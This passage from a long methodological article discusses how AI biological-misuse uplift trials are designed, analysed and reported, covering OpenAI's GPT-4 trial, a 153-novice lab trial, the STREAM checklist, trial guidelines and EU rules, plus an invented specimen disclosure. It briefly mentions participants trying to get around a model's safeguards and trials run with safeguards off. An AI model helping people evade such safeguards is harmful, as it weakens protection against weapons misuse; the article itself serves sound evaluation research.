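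With these values, the formula becomes n = 15.7 / d². A trial needs about 63 people per group to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. With 10 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only an effect of at least about 1.25 standard deviations, and the formula slightly underestimates the number of people needed when groups are this small. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the model would have to raise the average by about 25 points for a trial of that size to reliably detect the effect.

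Small trials can also exaggerate effects. With 10 people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, the trial has roughly a one in five chance of a significant result, and any such result will overstate the effect by at least three quarters. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see a series of small trials with alarmingly large effects.

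### When uplift is a multiple

Some reports express uplift as a ratio, for example by stating that participants with the model scored 2.5 times as high as the control group. Ratios from small trials are very imprecise. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by working with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately:

√(c₁² / n₁ + c₂² / n₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are each group's standard deviation divided by its mean, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For two groups of nine people, with standard deviations half as large as their means, the standard error is √(0.25/9 + 0.25/9), or about 0.24. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.46, and converting that back from a logarithm gives a factor of about 1.59. Dividing and multiplying 2.5 by this factor gives a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.0.

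Suppose the developer has set a threshold of threefold uplift. The trial is good evidence that the model helps, because the whole interval lies above 1, but it can't show which side of the threshold the model is on. Relying on the measured ratio of 2.5 to conclude that the model is below the threshold would be a considerable risk, because with groups of nine, a model whose true uplift was 3.5 would come out below 3 about a quarter of the time. The developer would need about 58 people per group to bring the top of the interval down to 3 with the same measured ratio.

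An uplift multiple also depends on how well people do without the model. If 10% of the control group succeed, threefold uplift means a success rate of 30%. If 40% succeed, threefold uplift is impossible because it would require a success rate of 120%. A developer that sets its threshold at threefold uplift could therefore stay below it just by choosing an easy task, and readers need the control group's result to notice this.

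### OpenAI's GPT-4 trial and its critics

An early public argument about these issues concerned the trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each cohort GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Participants had up to five hours to answer written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which group had written them. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how difficult they found each task.

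On a 10-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. OpenAI reported that none of the differences were statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. Refusals may therefore partly explain why the difference was smaller among the students.

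With 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI kept the sample small partly because of cost and partly to minimize the number of people who learned something about making biological threats by taking part. The second reason doesn't apply to most uplift trials on office work or programming.

OpenAI then made effects even harder to detect by correcting for multiple comparisons. Five outcomes on five tasks in two cohorts make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, 50 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 92% of the time. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Assuming OpenAI counted all 50, each difference had to meet a level of 0.001 instead of 0.05. By the sample-size formula, adapted to OpenAI's one-sided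 tests, the smallest effect detectable with 25 people per group rises from 0.70 standard deviations in a single test to 1.11 after the correction.

OpenAI undercut its headline result in a footnote, which said the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. It did not specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, criticized this footnote in a post about the trial. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies that try out many unrelated hypotheses and report whichever one seems to work. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate, and a single test of that question needs no correction. He added that a non-significant result can't prove there is no effect, especially with 25 people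 per group. He guessed that the mistake was accidental, but thought it had led OpenAI to understate the risk.

Marcus was largely right about the Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than necessary when outcomes are related. Accuracy and completeness scores came from the same answers, so they probably rose and fell together. In the same post, OpenAI warned that standard methods are designed to avoid false positives, while missing a real risk could do far more harm.

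Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, all five results would lean the same way. He also highlighted one task on which 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would occur about 17% of the time. Picking the most striking of five tasks after seeing the results also makes it more likely that the highlighted difference is due to chance.

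The objection, as Walsh (2024) summarised it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is that the results would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI's footnote supports this only for total accuracy. The trial is best read as weak evidence of some uplift, probably among experts, from a model now long out of date.

### Preregistration and the choice of outcome

Marcus called for a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test. To preregister a trial, researchers publish a dated plan of their question, outcomes and analysis before they collect data. If OpenAI had published a plan naming total accuracy as its main outcome, there would have been little to dispute. Without one, readers can't tell whether total accuracy was the obvious test all along or only looks that way because it gave a significant result.

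*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name one primary outcome in advance, along with the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They can still measure other outcomes, but should label those analyses as secondary or exploratory. If they have to depart from the plan, they should explain why. If they change the primary outcome, they should report results for both the old and new outcomes.

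However, committing to one outcome is risky because researchers choose it when they know least about how participants will perform. A poor choice can waste the main test of an expensive trial, and something like this happened in the largest public laboratory trial so far.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological sciences. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other 76 participants had only the internet.

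The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Both rates were far below what anyone had expected:

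| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Based on pilot simulations of each task, the researchers assumed that AI would raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power to detect that increase. Almost everyone failed, which made the sample much too small. Hong and colleagues estimate that if AI had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate itself, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 320 people per group at the usual two-sided 5% significance level.

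### Why small counts need exact methods

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives an interval of about −9 to +6 percentage points around the observed difference of −1.4. It relies on a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only four or five successes per group. A completion rate can't fall below zero, so the true rate could be further above 5.2% than below it.

Hong and colleagues used Wilson intervals, which allow for this lopsidedness, for each group's rate. The intervals are about 2% to 13% for the AI group and 3% to 14% for the internet group. Combining them gives an interval of about −10 to +7 points for the difference, slightly wider than the one from the simple formula.

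The researchers had preregistered a z-test for the main comparison, which depends on the same bell curve. They switched to Fisher's exact test after seeing how few people had finished, but before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the test to favour one side. Fisher's test treats the total of nine completers as fixed and calculates how likely each split between the groups would be by chance. If AI made no difference, at least four of the nine would be in the AI group about 76% of the time, so chance could easily produce the four observed. To reach significance, the AI group would have needed at least eight of the nine.

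The same data are less reassuring when expressed as a ratio. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A gain of more than about 7 percentage points looks unlikely, but AI could still have more than doubled a small chance of success. Whether the trial rules out a worrying effect therefore depends partly on whether a developer's threshold is stated in percentage points or as a multiple.

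### The estimate of 1.4 times

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. Their Bayesian model combined the data with stated starting assumptions and allowed for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that the success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying in that range and about an 85% chance of being above 1.

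The pooled model also estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, even though the AI group did slightly worse on that outcome. Pooling pulls the estimate for each task towards the average of the others, and the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps about equally across tasks, but there is some reason to doubt that it does. In the participants' chat logs, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong in the assembly task.

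Hong and colleagues suggest that their data probably rule out an effect above 2.6-fold on an average task. That would help show that uplift is below a threefold threshold, but not a twofold one. The bound applies only to beginners with four hours of training who used mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

Hong and colleagues' most promising single result was for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The P value was 0.059, just short of significance on a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, it was 0.025. The researchers didn't correct for testing four secondary outcomes, arguing that each task involves a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, which neither result meets. Their statement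 that AI "did improve cell culture performance" is therefore a little too confident, although the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

The researchers also split tasks two to five into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. A separate analysis of how far each person got put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is decent evidence that AI helped beginners get further, which would not have been visible if the trial had recorded only success or failure.

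### A stricter significance level

Researchers disagree about what to do about small, noisy trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, a tenth of the usual one. Its reasoning is that early studies set precedents in a young field, and that researchers have many choices that could produce a false positive. It would relax the level for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. It also recommends planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no good earlier estimate. With 80% power, the formula gives these group sizes:

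| True effect, in standard deviations | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |

According to the guidelines, checking whether AI helps one kind of participant more than another requires roughly another fourfold increase in sample size. Few laboratory trials could recruit that many people. A trial with 296 people per group would be almost four times the size of the one by Hong and colleagues.

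If a developer adopts the stricter significance level without recruiting more people, it will miss more real effects. A trial with 63 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations at the usual level of 0.05, but only a 50% chance at 0.005. The stricter level suits a company claiming that its product makes programmers faster, because the more serious mistake would be announcing a benefit that doesn't exist. But when a company is deciding whether its model helps people make weapons, overlooking a real effect is the more serious mistake, and the stricter level makes it more likely.

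The guidelines address this problem by telling researchers to treat P values as a continuous measure of evidence and to consider equivalence testing when they expect little or no effect. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and check whether the data exclude an effect that large. A developer that wanted to call its model safe would have to show that the top of the confidence interval lies below its threshold. A small trial would then count against the developer, because its wide interval would usually extend past the threshold.

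### The case for description

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory led its researchers to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

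Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with o1 had finished, compared with three without it. The researchers' stated definition of success was a positive test for the protein, which three people with o1 and two without it achieved. The ratio of the two groups' success rates is therefore 3.0, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on the outcome used. With groups of five, even five successes to none would not reach the 0.005 level in a two-sided exact test. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

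Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but don't claim to have shown it. They argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't suit uplift studies, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would instead record what participants do and which mistakes they make at each stage, and give these observations as much weight as the numbers. In preparatory sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Such observations led the researchers to an idea that comparing success rates would not have produced, which is that developers might reduce misuse by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

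Description can't show whether people would have done just as well without the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues reply that nobody currently needs uplift studies to make a go/no-go decision. That claim is hard to reconcile with developers' safety frameworks, in which crossing a threshold triggers stronger safeguards. Variation between people is also a reason to recruit more of them, since random assignment balances large groups better than small ones.

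Their rule of thumb for sample size is unconvincing too. They suggest that the size of the treatment group should be roughly the inverse of the chance that an attacker would give up on AI after a failure, so a 1% chance means about 100 people. But an attacker's persistence doesn't determine how often the model helps. If the model enabled one user in 100 to succeed, a group of 100 would include no such user 37% of the time. The researchers do acknowledge that there is no objective way to find the best size, and that a larger study is more likely to capture important interactions between people and AI.

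A single trial can use both approaches. The guidelines also recommend interviews, screen recordings and chat logs, and Hong and colleagues collected detailed records alongside their preregistered test. These records help explain the disappointing result. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

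A task can be too easy or too hard to show uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues want tasks that few or none of the control group can complete, because an easy task leaves no room for the model to help. In the larger trial, the control group's completion rate was 6.6%, but the AI group failed just as often. Breaking a task into stages reduces the problem, since some participants will get through the early stages even if nobody finishes. Romero-Severson and colleagues would also let people who fail one stage start the next, so that every participant provides data on every stage.

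Because such trials take too long to repeat for every new model, Romero-Severson and colleagues propose that a consortium run one or a few large ones, find out exactly where AI helps, and build automated tests around those points. Developers could run these tests on each release. The tests would show only whether a new model can give the kind of help that mattered in the original trial, and might miss a kind of help that no participant had received.

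## Proposed reporting checklists and what they require

Developers already have most of the details readers need, such as sample sizes and time limits. Several groups have written checklists to get these details published, and a few laws now require developers to publish some information about their safety tests. STREAM is the checklist written most directly for model reports.

### How STREAM works

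Version 1 of STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

- the link between a test and the threat it is meant to measure (3 criteria)
- how the designers built and marked the test (9)
- the effort made to get the best out of the model (3)
- the model's results (3)
- the baseline (5)
- the conclusions the developer draws (5)

Not all the criteria apply to every test. Three of the marking criteria apply only to human graders, and three only to grading by a model. Three of the baseline criteria, those on experts, scores and conditions discussed earlier, apply only to reports with a human baseline, and the other two only to reports without one. A test with a human baseline and one kind of grader therefore has to meet 23 criteria.

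A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. In one example that McCaslin and colleagues wrote, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds of discussion that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and a higher score highly concerning. If a model is well behind the best available, its developer can simply compare it with a stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that, with such comparisons, each new model can look acceptable beside the last while absolute ability keeps rising.

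To meet the criteria on conclusions, a developer reports what results would have changed its mind, whether it registered this in advance, how long its staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed. In the example, a fictional developer tells the UK and US government institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. These include scoring above the expert average on two or more benchmarks and uplift of at least 30 percentage points. Such a commitment makes it harder for a developer to dismiss the experts as a poor comparison after its model beats them.

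Each criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. A report earns 1 point for a criterion if it gives everything in the minimum part and all or most of the full credit part, 0.5 if it gives only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. Adding up the points would be misleading, because a report that left out everything about its baseliners but met the other 20 criteria would score 87%.

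McCaslin and colleagues had five people grade two model reports with a near-final draft of their checklist to see whether different readers would give similar marks, then clarified the wording. They don't say how closely the five agreed, although one of their own criteria is that a report should give this information when people grade a test.

A developer could also complete a checklist without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking concrete questions, such as whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key, instead of vague ones about how the designers developed the test. This works fairly well for facts every study has, like the number of participants, but badly for criteria that apply only in some cases. If a developer recruited all its experts from one laboratory and doesn't mention it, the report looks the same as one with nothing to disclose.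 McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to spot this.

Developers can fairly object that reporting adds work when release schedules are tight. McCaslin and colleagues address this with a three-page fill-in-the-blank template. Developers complete part of it once and the rest for each test. Ten tests of the kind described above would need up to 185 answers, 18 for each test and 5 shared ones, although developers can share some of the others too. Most of the answers are facts that the people who ran the test already know, so the template keeps the work of reporting manageable, but it doesn't reduce the work of running the baseline itself.

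Version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, apart from provisional advice on uplift trials in its appendix. McCaslin and colleagues say that the benchmark criteria are not sufficient for a trial. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* still described version 1 as current, and the trial guidelines published in 2026 cite no later version.

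### What trials can borrow from medicine

The appendix to STREAM refers researchers to medicine, which has long experience of reporting trials with people. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting the results of a finished trial, and SPIRIT is a checklist for the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial starts. Both checklists have 2025 editions. A reader who has both the protocol and the report can compare what the researchers planned with what they did.

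CONSORT's flow diagram, which shows how many people remained in each group at each stage, is one of the most useful things to borrow. Suppose a trial assigns 100 people to each group, and 30 succeed with AI and 20 without it. Five people drop out of the AI group, and 30 drop out of the control group because they are discouraged. None of the dropouts would have succeeded. Among those who finished, the success rates are 32% and 29%, so the model seems to add only 3 percentage points. Among everyone assigned, it adds 10. Without the number of dropouts in each group, a reader can't tell that the 3-point figure is misleading.

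Both checklists also have versions for trials of clinical AI, published in 2020. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the algorithm's version, the source of its training data, its update policy and how people worked with it. SPIRIT-AI requires researchers to specify, before the trial begins, the system's intended use, input data and interface, and how they will handle updates.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, these checklists assume a medical setting with a fixed product, clinical outcomes and an established regulator. A general-purpose chatbot can change during a trial, and control participants can access it far more easily than patients can get an experimental drug. Outsiders often can't inspect the model, so they need the prompts and logs to understand what it did. The guidelines also list two other problems, poor outcome measures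 and missing detail on how participants accepted or edited the model's answers.

This criticism is a little overstated. According to the guidelines themselves, CONSORT-AI already covers versions, updates and the interaction between people and AI. The bigger gaps are changes the researchers don't control and AI use in the control group. The guidelines also cite the 2010 edition of CONSORT and the 2013 edition of SPIRIT, so the 2025 editions may have filled some of the other gaps.

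### The 33 guidelines for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper, tries to fill these gaps with five principles. Three are construct, internal and external validity, which Paskov and colleagues also use. Another is statistical conclusion validity, which means that the numbers support the claimed effect. The last covers transparency, repeatability and verification, which means that outsiders can see what the researchers did and check it.

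Each of the 33 guidelines sets out practical steps, the reasons for them, the stage of research they apply to and the principles they serve. Apart from those on sample size, outcomes, contamination and grading, these matter most for a published trial:

- The title names the type of trial, the participants, the AI tool and the comparison. The abstract states whether the researchers set out to show that AI is better, no worse or equivalent.
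- Researchers disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and flag any support from the company whose product they are testing. Free access to a model counts as support.
- Before collecting data, they write down how they expect AI to help and how it might fail to, for example because participants ignore it or copy its errors. If the trial then finds no uplift, they have a list of explanations to check.
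- They report harms in both groups, including over-reliance on AI and loss of skill, and treat uneven dropout as a possible sign of harm.
- They deposit anonymised data, code and study materials in a public repository.

Some checklist items fit badly with research on misuse. The ethics guideline suggests offering the control group access to the AI afterwards, which would be a poor idea in a biology trial that used a model without safeguards.

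Publishing all the study materials is a bigger problem. The guidelines rank transparency in four levels. At the first, researchers disclose whether they followed each practice. At the second, they share the data, code and materials, and at the third, an independent party verifies them. The fourth concerns whether the result holds up when others repeat the analysis, analyse the data differently or run a new trial. The second and third levels each build on the one before, so a biology trial whose materials are too hazardous to publish would formally stay at the first, even if a government institute had checked everything. An exception for materials shared in confidence would fix this.

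Having outsiders check an analysis is worthwhile. The guidelines cite a large study in the social and behavioural sciences in which other researchers reanalysed published data. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original estimate. When a threshold depends on the size of the uplift, analysts who agree that a model helps may therefore still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

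The paper acknowledges that its guidelines are demanding and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials. It still argues against adopting only some of them, because they depend on one another. For example, registering a plan gives little protection if researchers don't then report all their outcomes. This is a good reason to keep some guidelines together, but it is a weak argument against starting with disclosure alone, since readers benefit from knowing a trial's dropout numbers and funding even if the trial was mediocre.

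### Broader checklists and automated records

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers the evaluation of general-purpose AI (GPAI) more broadly. Its checklist follows an evaluation through design, implementation, execution and documentation. McCaslin and colleagues list some of its items, including registering the analysis in advance, specifying prompts and computing budgets, and giving baseline scores for comparison. For more detail on human baselines, they recommend a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues.

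Government bodies haven't gone much further. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, covers automated tests. It states that human baselines should be "statistically robust" but leaves uplift trials out of scope. For those, it refers readers to the RAND document, whose suggestions RAND itself calls preliminary.

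*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes the more specific proposal that model reports include scores for people alone, the model alone and people with the model, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The model-alone score is a useful addition because it shows how much of the model's ability the participants failed to use, as it did in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, doubt that manual checklists will work at scale, arguing that they repeat work developers already do for model reports and that this kind of documentation has had little uptake. They propose software that gathers published results, fills in a common record and flags what is missing, without assigning grades. Across 635 benchmarks, the median record was 10.7% complete. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers'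 records contained 0.0% of the basic settings needed to rerun a test, compared with 16.6% for outsiders' records. Some of these gaps may exist because the software didn't collect details that were in a report's text.

Reuel and colleagues include baselines and human participants in their framework, but their software mainly covers items likely to appear in published material. It cannot extract details of a human comparison that the developer never wrote down, such as who the experts were or how long they had.

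McCaslin and colleagues are more hopeful about checklists. They cite the reproducibility checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2019, and the wide adoption of such standards at other conferences. But a conference can reject a paper, whereas a company publishes its model report on its own website. Probably only a regulator could have similar power over a company.

### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

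The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models. They can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or show that they comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to request information or recall a model began a year later. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that the strictest duties would affect only about 5 to 15 companies.

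A company that signs the Code commits to state-of-the-art evaluations. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, lists uplift studies only as an example of these, along with benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. So a signatory could probably meet the commitment without running an uplift study if its other tests were good enough.

The Code sets stricter requirements for the quality of the tests a signatory does run. Its third appendix requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarizes the same appendix and adds that elicitation must match what people likely to misuse the model could do. A trial whose control group secretly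 used chatbots would be hard to reconcile with the internal validity requirement. If the treatment group faced safeguards that a capable attacker could bypass, the trial would probably not meet the elicitation requirement. But the Code does not appear to set a minimum number of baseliners or specify what a control group may use.

The public may also see less than the regulator. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might put the Code into practice. In an August version, the developer publishes summaries of its model report only "as necessary". A developer could therefore describe its control group fully to the authorities and barely mention it in public.

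California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require public reporting of safety evaluations. Neither appears to require a human baseline or uplift trial, or to specify how developers must describe one. A company could probably comply by reporting that "the model outperforms experts" without stating how many experts took part. The law currently requires some testing and reporting, but nearly all the detail about human comparisons is only recommended.

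### The checklists side by side

The table compares STREAM's criteria for benchmarks, its provisional advice on trials and the 33 trial guidelines.

| Item | STREAM, benchmarks | STREAM, advice on trials | Trial guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, field, and education or experience | Definition of the target group, education and experience | Subject knowledge and AI experience in each group |
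| Recruitment | Method and likely biases | Method and effects of a convenience sample | Entry criteria and numbers at each stage |
| Model | Exact version and safeguards | Models, safeguards, tools and AI training | Fixed version and shared prompts |
| Conditions without AI | Time limit and resources | Steps taken to keep AI out | Same interface with AI switched off |
| Rule-breaking | Any problems observed | Notable cases and their likely effect | Usage logs and results by assigned group |
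| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals | What the sample can and can't show | Effect size, 95% interval and exact P value |
| Advance plan | What would have changed the conclusion | Points to trial registries | Public registration and all deviations |
| Interests | Graders' institutions | No specific item | Funding, free model access and conflicts |
| Hazardous detail | Confirmation by an outside body | As much detail as is safe | No specific item |

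The trial guidelines are the best starting point for a developer reporting an uplift trial, but they have no specific item on safeguards or hazardous detail. STREAM covers both, and its criteria on conclusions connect the trial to a decision about the model.

### A specimen disclosure

This disclosure covers the main items in the table. The trial, the model and the institute are invented.

> We ran a randomised trial comparing Harbor 3 plus web search with web search alone. We screened 520 adults, recruited through advertisements and evening classes in two cities, and enrolled 340. None had studied biology after leaving school, and 60% used a chatbot every week. After everyone had two hours of AI training, a university statistician randomly assigned 170 people to each group, balancing the groups for AI experience. This sample gave us at least 80% power to detect a rise from 20% to 38% at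 the 0.005 level. Participants had eight hours to diagnose four failed experiments with harmless bacteria, working on a computer. One group used Harbor 3 (version of 14 May 2026, safeguards off). The other had the same workspace without the model, and we blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. Everyone earned $30 an hour, plus $50 for each correct diagnosis. Our registered main outcome was at least three correct diagnoses. Two graders who didn't know the groups marked every answer (Cohen's kappa 0.81). With Harbor 3, 68 of 170 people succeeded (40%), compared with 34 of 170 without it (20%), a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval 10.5 to 29.5, P = 0.00006). We analysed everyone in their assigned group and counted the 22 people who left early (9 with Harbor 3, 13 without) as failures. Six control participants admitted using a chatbot, and leaving them out makes the difference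 21 points. Harbor 3 alone succeeded in 31 of 50 runs (62%, interval 48% to 74%). Before the trial, we told the National AI Institute that we would strengthen our safeguards unless the whole interval lay below 25 points. It does not, so we have strengthened them. Our staff had 12 working days to consider the results and did not disagree about them. We paid for the trial and supplied the model. A university ran it with ethics approval, and no participant reported harm. The plan, anonymised data and code are in the registry. We are withholding the four cases, but the Institute has read them and the full protocol, and confirms that this summary is accurate. The results apply to beginners making written diagnoses and may not extend to laboratory work.

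The disclosure is less than a page long, and from it a reader can recalculate the main result and see that Harbor 3 did better alone than its users did with it. A longer protocol would still have to cover the rest of the guidelines, such as results by type of participant and checks using other analysis methods.

Withholding the cases and having an independent party vouch for them follows McCaslin and colleagues' recommended approach to hazardous detail. How much this reassures readers depends on what that party confirms. The invented institute read the cases and checked the summary. If it had only acknowledged receiving the cases, readers would have learned little. Even with the fuller statement, readers have to rely on the institute's judgement that the cases were a fair test.

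Developers can sometimes publish part of the hazardous material rather than withhold all of it. In one of STREAM's examples, the developer blacks out a pathogen's name and the steps of a procedure, but shows the structure of the question, the approximate length of the missing text and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. This gives an outside biologist some idea of what the experts faced. Most facts about the people in a study don't need to be redacted. A sample size, time limit or confidence interval doesn't help anyone make a weapon, so hazard is rarely a good reason to leave one out.

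## Human baselines in developers' reports, measured and borrowed

A developer can get a human baseline for its model report by testing people itself or by reusing results from an earlier or outside study. Reuse is common in biology. When Ho and Berg charted AI progress on 11 biology and chemistry benchmarks in June 2025, they took the human scores from a few research papers.

Reusing an existing baseline is often sensible because it saves the cost of recruiting specialists and lets readers compare several companies' models with the same group of people. A developer also can't easily bias a score that outsiders collected before its model existed. But the test people took has to match the one given to the model, and a developer that didn't run the original study can easily miss a difference.

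### How a reused baseline goes wrong

The questions may have changed since the experts took the test. Suppose experts averaged 60% on a 200-question test, and its designers later found that 50 of the questions had faulty answer keys. The experts had scored only 20% on those, because the keys marked their correct answers wrong. On the remaining 150 questions, they averaged 73%. If a developer's model scores 68% on the corrected test and the developer compares that with the old 60%, it will report that the model leads the experts by eight points, when the model actually trails them by about five.

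Changing the answer format can make a borrowed human baseline even less comparable with a model's score. Picking one right answer from a list is much easier than finding every right answer on it, and writing an answer from scratch is usually harder than recognising one. These changes don't affect people and models equally, so a developer can't correct an old human score by adding or subtracting a standard number of points.

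The conditions may differ too, for example if the experts had 30 minutes per question and the developer lets its model search the web for an hour.

An old baseline can mislead even though people's abilities change slowly. If the questions were published after the experts answered them, a newer model may have been trained on the answers, an advantage the experts didn't have. Tools also improve, so someone who did a data-analysis task in 2018 had worse software than someone doing it today.

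When several published human scores exist, a developer that reuses one can also pick the most convenient. McCaslin and colleagues mention that companies have a similar habit of comparing their models with outdated scores for competitors' models.

STREAM requires the model report itself to describe the test people took, even when outsiders ran it. This helps to catch such mismatches, because a developer that has to describe the test must first look up how it worked, and is then much more likely to notice that its own test was different. This is probably a better argument for the rule than helping readers, since a citation is often enough for a patient reader.

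### The October 2025 audit

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports from 2025 with the STREAM standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predate STREAM, so the audit shows how closely the companies' existing practices matched it, not whether they broke a commitment. The auditors, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, also co-wrote STREAM. They deliberately chose companies that were already fairly open. Some others had published no report on their flagship models, or too little about chemical and biological tests to be worth grading.

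For most tests, two auditors separately judged whether the report satisfied each applicable criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down their reasons. All three auditors then met to settle disagreements, and voted in the few cases where they couldn't agree. Only one auditor initially graded Gemini's report because time was short. Before finalising their judgements, the auditors sent them to the companies and considered any objections. The audit did not cover uplift trials.

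To summarise the results, the auditors took the best mark that any test in any of the reports received on each criterion. By this measure, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8.

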